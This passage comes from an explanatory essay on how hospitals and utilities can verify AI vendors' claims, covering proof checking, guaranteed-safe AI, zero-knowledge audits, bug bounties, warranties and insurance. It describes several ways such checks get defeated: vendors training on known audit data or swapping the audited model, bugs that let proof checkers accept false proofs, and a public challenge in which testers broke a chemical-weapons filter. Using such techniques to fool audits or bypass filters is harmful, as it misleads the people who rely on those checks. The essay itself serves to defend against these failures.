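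Four kinds of design use this principle, and each leaves the outsider with something to take on trust.

| Design | Who does the work | What the outsider still has to trust | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The developer writes the proof and a small program checks it | The checker, and their own reading of the statement proved | That the statement fits the real ward or grid |
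| Cryptographic or hardware evidence | The developer's computers produce it and the operator's software checks it | The cryptography or the chip maker, and whoever chose the test data | That the test was a good one |
| A claim that can fail | The developer sets a pass mark and other people look for failures | That somebody looked hard enough | That very rare failures never happen |
| Money | The developer or an insurer promises to pay | That the payer can and will pay | Why the system fails |

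### Proofs that a computer checks

In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that it obeys the customer's safety rules, and the customer's computer checks the proof before running the program. The customer doesn't have to know who wrote the proof or how.

*Keel* (2026) applies the idea to Linux, which lets users load small programs into its core. Keel's developers built a checker for proofs about those programs, then proved that the checker is logically sound and cannot leak memory. They wrote the proofs with AI tools from Anthropic and Google, but did not have to trust either tool, because Lean checked every proof.

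AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system, in 102 days. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of the 6,657 lines in the system's core. Nobody has to read them, because a proof checker called Rocq confirms that they establish the final theorem. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor that the proof relies on.

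A reader first has to trust the checker. In the talk *Lean*, Leonardo de Moura, chief architect of the Lean proof system, tells listeners that they need to trust only its small kernel, which checks the finished proof. In the summer of 2026, people and AI models found several ways to make that kernel accept invalid proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a bug. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

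The usual defence is to run a second, independently written checker. The checker nanoda did not have this bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026), but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a separate one in nanoda. Release notes from August (Lean, 2026) describe a false proof that both programs accepted because of the same mistake. A second checker adds less assurance if its developers reason like those who wrote the first.

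These bugs matter less to an operator than they may seem to, because exploiting them took deliberate effort and an honest vendor's proof is very unlikely to depend on one. An operator that suspects dishonesty can use several up-to-date checkers and rerun them after each bug fix, which is cheaper than having a certifier visit a hospital again.

Understanding the statement is harder. *ProofVMM* (2026) lists criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard drew up for a valid Lean proof. The file must build cleanly, the theorem must match a statement people already trust, the proof must establish exactly that theorem, and an independent kernel must accept it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof can leave people with only the task of checking that the theorem is the one they meant.

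For the fluid-flow problem, a mathematician can fairly easily compare the Lean file with the Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording, which OpenAI had no hand in choosing. The institute named the problem in 2000, and its official formulation has four versions, labelled A to D. OpenAI proved C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid.

A ward alarm has no such official statement. The vendor writes both the statement and the proof, and the robot experiments showed how often readers approve rules that permit a disaster. A medical society could publish standard statements for common devices, such as a maximum dose for a pump. Hospitals would then need to check only that the vendor had proved the standard statement for the version it sells. Even then, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a safety proof is about a model of how a program runs, and something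 else has to show that the model matches the system in service.

### "Guaranteed safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending proofs from software to its effects on the world. In its design, a world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability, such as at most a 1% chance of overheating.

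Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts. An AI tool proposes a switch that would add 15 megawatts, and the world model predicts that the line's load over the next hour will be between 60 and 80. The highest possible total is 95, so the verifier approves the switch. The grid's engineers don't need to know how the tool arrived at its proposal, but they do need to ask whether the load could exceed 80, which they can check against ten years of records. If a heat wave pushes the load to 90, the switch will overload the line at 105 megawatts, even though the verifier's proof was correct.

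Critics focus on that weakness. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal has "just moved it around a bit", because the developer must now convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He also says that even small modern models are far too large for verification tools. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a related point about the Perseverance spacecraft, whose engineers had guarantees that the onboard software would run as designed, but none that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars.

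*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model must be true but need not be exact. For example, a prediction that the load on a power line will be between 60 and 80 megawatts is good enough if the load stays in that range. A monitor can also track the load and switch control to a simpler backup system when it passes 80 megawatts. The paper concedes that the method would not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for power grids and supply chains.

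That concession rules out most of what a hospital would want to know about an alarm, since the result depends on what nurses do. The case for a utility is stronger. Verifying each proposed action removes the need to verify the whole neural network, which answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection about size. It also covers combinations of events that have never occurred, which no trial can do. But the worst blackouts may well begin with something the modellers left out, and the guarantee would not apply to those.

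The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this idea through a programme launched by David Dalrymple, who co-wrote the proposal. In an interview published in November 2025 (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple describes cancelling the selection of a team for one of the programme's main parts and broadening another, which had focused on controlling physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now sets out plans for an open toolkit that "fleets of AI agents" can use to produce verified software and other products. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress in AI and names cybersecurity as the first application. Utilities may therefore get better-verified software from the programme sooner than a guaranteed grid controller.

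### Was this the model that passed the test?

A vendor can pass an audit with one model and then sell another, as the French implant maker did with its gel. Cryptography can prevent this without revealing the model to anyone. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examine schemes that work roughly as follows. For the ward alarm, a safe version would have five steps:

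1. The vendor commits to its model. Software combines the model with a random number to make a short code, which it gives to the auditor. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the vendor cannot later pretend that it belongs to a different one.
2. The auditor sends the vendor records of past hospital stays that the vendor has never seen.
3. The vendor runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model caught, for example, 90% of deteriorating patients. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.
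4. The auditor's software checks the proof, and the auditor signs and publishes the code.
5. On the ward, every score arrives with another proof that it came from the committed model. The hospital's software checks the proof and displays "pass" or "fail".

Checking a calculation can take less computation than repeating it because the checker tests it at random points. Suppose somebody claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) always equals x² + 6x + 6. The two sides are equal when x is 0 but differ at every other value. At 10, they are 156 and 166. The real systems turn the model's calculations into much longer formulas and choose test values from such a large range that a false claim will almost certainly fail the check.

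The order of the first two steps is crucial. Luck and colleagues found that many published schemes use public test data or let the vendor see the data before committing. A dishonest vendor can then design its training data so that the model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. In one of their attacks, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine schemes they studied were at least partly vulnerable, even though the cryptography worked as intended.

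A lawyer can check the order of events by asking for the date the vendor committed and the date it first received the test data. The lawyer should also ask whether the auditor has used the same records before, since a vendor may have learned about them in an earlier audit. A hospital can use an even better source of fresh data, its future patients, because no vendor can have seen their data.

These proofs are still slow for language models. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for an existing system on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Producing a 64-token response, about a short paragraph, took 94.55 milliseconds on a 192-core machine, and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. The paper's own method splits the proof into parts that the machine can work on at the same time, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster. Even if the full speed-up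 applied here, the proof would take about 22 seconds.

*Beyond Training* (2026) looked at four AI vendors and found that none offered such proofs. It estimates that proofs for the largest models would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. The ward alarm would probably be much cheaper to prove, because it does far less arithmetic than a language model. The hospital could also demand proofs for only some of the scores. If the vendor secretly used another model for 5% of patients, a random sample of 100 scores would include at least one from that model 99.4% of the time. The vendor would have to send all the scores before learning which ones the hospital had picked.

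Auditors can use similar proofs without involving a hospital. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one for language models, in which a developer shows that a stated score came from running particular weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on a known set of texts, without the auditor having to repeat the calculation. But if the developer knew the texts before finishing the model, a correctly calculated score could still be misleading. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes an earlier system that can check training data for copyright violations without exposing the data.

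Hardware can do the same job faster. Some processors have a sealed area that runs a program and signs a record of exactly which program and model it ran. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed running safety tests this way in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The operator then has to trust the chip maker and assume that nobody has broken into the sealed area, rather than relying on mathematics alone.

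If the alarm runs on the hospital's own computers, the IT department can also calculate a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint on the certifier's report. This takes a few minutes and no knowledge of machine learning. It doesn't work when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the hospital doesn't have the file.

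### Claims that can turn out to be wrong

These designs don't help if the claim is too vague to be false. "Clinically validated," for example, is compatible with almost any result. A developer can make a claim easier to check by stating in advance what would refute it.

Medicine already has proposals for checking claims after purchase. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends setting thresholds in advance that trigger a pause and an investigation, and restarting the system only after the problem is fixed. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that hospitals need contractual rights to see version histories, suspend the system and return to an earlier version. Without those rights, a hospital could find that the system had crossed a threshold and still have to keep it running until the contract ended.

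A vendor can also publish its own defeaters, the "unless" statements that could undermine the claim. If the claim holds "unless nurses enter vital signs more than an hour late," the chief nurse can measure next week how often they do. A vendor that lists ten such conditions may look less confident than a rival that lists none, so buyers should reward vendors for listing them. Otherwise, vendors will stop.

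Developers can offer rewards for counterexamples so that other people look for failures. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a filter meant to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons. Testers of an earlier version had spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a single method that defeated it on every question. Within about a week, four of the 339 public participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000, as it reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The earlier testing result was accurate, but it was weaker evidence of the filter's security than it sounded.

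When nobody claims the reward, the value of that silence depends on how hard people tried. If a flaw exists, let q be the chance that the search would have found it. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is sound by

1 ÷ (1 − q)

If a search finds no flaw, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of about 1.1 when the search had a 10% chance of finding an existing flaw, and tenfold when it had a 90% chance. A hospital should therefore ask how many people looked, for how long, and with what access. An unclaimed $500 reward on a page nobody visits is almost no evidence for the claim. Hospitals also can't give strangers access to patients' records, so searchers would have to use invented or anonymised ones.

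Examples of behaviour are easier to judge than formulas. The vendor could give the committee 20 short patient histories and state what the alarm will do for each. A nurse might notice that the alarm stays silent for a man whose oxygen saturation has fallen to 84%, a problem that a logician would not spot by reading the specification. But correct behaviour in 20 examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour for the next patient.

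Software can test cases that the examples don't cover. Hypothesis, a free testing tool that Hatfield-Dodds maintained, checks a program against a general rule by trying many random inputs. The committee could propose a rule such as "if oxygen falls and nothing else changes, the score must not go down". If the alarm breaks the rule, the tool can produce an example patient that shows this, and the nurse can decide whether it matters. Failing to find such a patient doesn't prove that the alarm always follows the rule, but the nurse understands exactly what was tested.

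Stronger evidence can be harder for outsiders to understand. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines a "behavior certificate" as a piece of evidence together with a conclusion about a model's behaviour, and suggests grading each one out of five for correctness, relevance and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof might get 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance and for lay understanding. A test on data that the developer held back might get 4 for all three.

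These grades are one researcher's illustration, not measurements of readers, and Shen warns that a good result at one hospital may not carry over to another. They still show why the strongest evidence in a vendor's folder can be the least useful. Shen recommends describing each certificate twice, in precise terms for specialists and in plain language for everyone else, because plain wording tends to be ambiguous. For the alarm, the precise version should settle disputes, and the vendor should attach examples showing where the two versions might differ.

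### When somebody pays for being wrong

A committee that can't judge a vendor's claim may still be able to judge a promise to pay if the claim is false. Suppose the vendor of the ward alarm promises to refund $100,000 if the alarm catches fewer than 80 of the hospital's next 100 deteriorating patients. If the alarm's true detection rate is 90%, the vendor has less than one chance in 1,000 of paying, so the promise costs it under $100 on average. If the true rate is 70%, the vendor will almost certainly pay, and the promise costs it about $98,000 on average.

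The offer is evidence of quality because it costs the maker of a good alarm little but would ruin the maker of a bad one. A refund capped at $2,000 would be much weaker evidence, since the maker of a bad alarm could treat it as a cost of sales. The offer also stops being evidence if the vendor decides whether the alarm has failed, or is likely to close before it has to pay. The same is true if an insurer pays and charges good and bad vendors the same premium, in which case the warranty only moves the loss from the hospital to the insurer.

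Actual contracts often fall short. *Let's Talk About Warranties in AI Transactions for Health Care Organizations*, by the American law firm Thompson Coburn, describes warranties as legally binding assurances that need particular care for AI because its performance depends heavily on the customer's data and set-up. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist* advises hospitals to replace broad guarantees of accuracy with specific measures and to define how they will test them. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* lists unenforceable performance guarantees among the reasons health care AI projects fail at the purchasing stage.

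The promises a vendor refuses to make can be just as informative. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Ontario's guidance on AI that writes clinical notes tells health-care providers to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because most health care is high-risk. A lawyer can find such a clause in ten minutes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, recommends that hospitals negotiate around disclaimers that shift liability to them, according to Stanford HAI. If the vendor refuses, the hospital learns how much financial risk the vendor will accept for its sales claims. Refusal doesn't prove that the product is bad, because many companies use the same cautious standard contract for everything.

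Insurers have begun to back promises about AI. Munich Re's *aiSure* covers vendors that guarantee a model's performance. One of its customers, Barker, values luxury goods that lenders accept as collateral and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong. This works well because a sale eventually reveals the price. Other insured products detect fraud, block cyberattacks or warn of earthquakes, but Munich Re's list of examples includes no ward alarm. The company describes the insurance as suited to frequent, small losses, whereas a utility may fear one enormous blackout.

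Chaucer and Armilla sell a different kind of cover. Armilla's part, which Lloyd's of London supports, covers inaccurate outputs and performance shortfalls, according to Reinsurance News. The limit for AI losses is $25 million or more per organisation, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. The premium would be a better guide than the limit to how likely the insurer thinks a loss is, because the limit only shows how much it might pay.

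The start-up AIUC wants insurance premiums to show outsiders how safe an AI agent is. It plans to combine a standard for agents, audits that try to make them fail, and insurance priced by their safety (Fortune, 2025). An insurer that approves a bad product loses money, which gives it a reason to be strict that an ordinary certifier may lack. But it also earns nothing from a customer it turns away, so competition for customers could make it less careful.

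For now, the price of AI insurance is a crude guide to risk. techUK (2026) points out that insurers have no long record of AI failures to base prices on, and may unknowingly insure many companies that depend on the same model. In health care, they may also struggle to tell whether the hospital, the vendor or the clinician caused the harm. Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has drawn up scenarios to help insurers think about losses, including scan-reading software that misses a disease and note-taking software that records the wrong symptoms, but insurers who work from scenarios are still partly guessing.

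A hospital can learn more from an insurer by asking for two quotes, each assuming a different alarm, than by asking for one. If the premium is $40,000 with one alarm and $90,000 with its rival, the insurer has seen a difference worth asking about. If the premium is the same with any alarm, or with none, the hospital learns nothing about the product from it.

Liability in court is an even weaker signal, because it comes late and nobody knows how large it will be. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* says developers could be liable for a tool they tested poorly or one that fails to perform as advertised, but that there is little formal precedent. A vendor that expects no lawsuit for ten years has little reason to let the prospect affect its claims today. A contract with a refund after six months is likely to affect those claims more.

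### One claim, rewritten

A typical brochure for the ward alarm might claim that it is "clinically validated, highly accurate and safe for use on adult wards". Nobody on the committee could show this to be false. The vendor could instead write:

> We will run version 3.1, with the alarm threshold at 60, in shadow mode on your adult general wards. It will warn of at least 80 of the next 100 patients who die there or move to intensive care, between 1 and 24 hours beforehand. It will sound for no more than 130 patients in every 1,000. You will do the counting. If the alarm misses either target, you may cancel and we will refund $100,000. Any change of version restarts the test. We make no claim about response times where a nurse has more than six patients.

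At the rates in the thousand-patient example, a hospital with 10,000 ward stays a year would finish the test in about six months. Non-specialists can check most of it:

| Part of the claim | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The version is 3.1 | Head of IT | Compare the file's fingerprint at the start and the end, or require signed records if the vendor hosts the model |
| The vendor has not seen the test data | Lawyer | Confirm that the fingerprint is older than the first admission in the test |
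| It warns of 80 of 100 patients | Nurse or records clerk | Compare the times of alarms with deaths and transfers |
| It sounds for at most 130 per 1,000 | Records clerk | Count patients with at least one alarm |
| The hospital can cancel and get its money back | Lawyer | Read the contract, and check that the vendor or its insurer can pay |
| No claim above six patients per nurse | Chief nurse | Look at the staff rota |

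A statistician should still spend an hour on the pass mark before anyone signs. An alarm that really catches 70% of deteriorating patients would pass this test about one time in 60, but one that catches 75% would pass about one time in seven. If that difference matters to the committee, it may want a larger test. The statistician would also notice that 100 patients are too few to compare men with women or young patients with old ones.

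The last sentence of the new claim may be the most useful to this hospital, which has eleven patients per nurse at night. It lets the chief nurse see that the vendor has promised nothing about whether anyone will reach the bedside in time.
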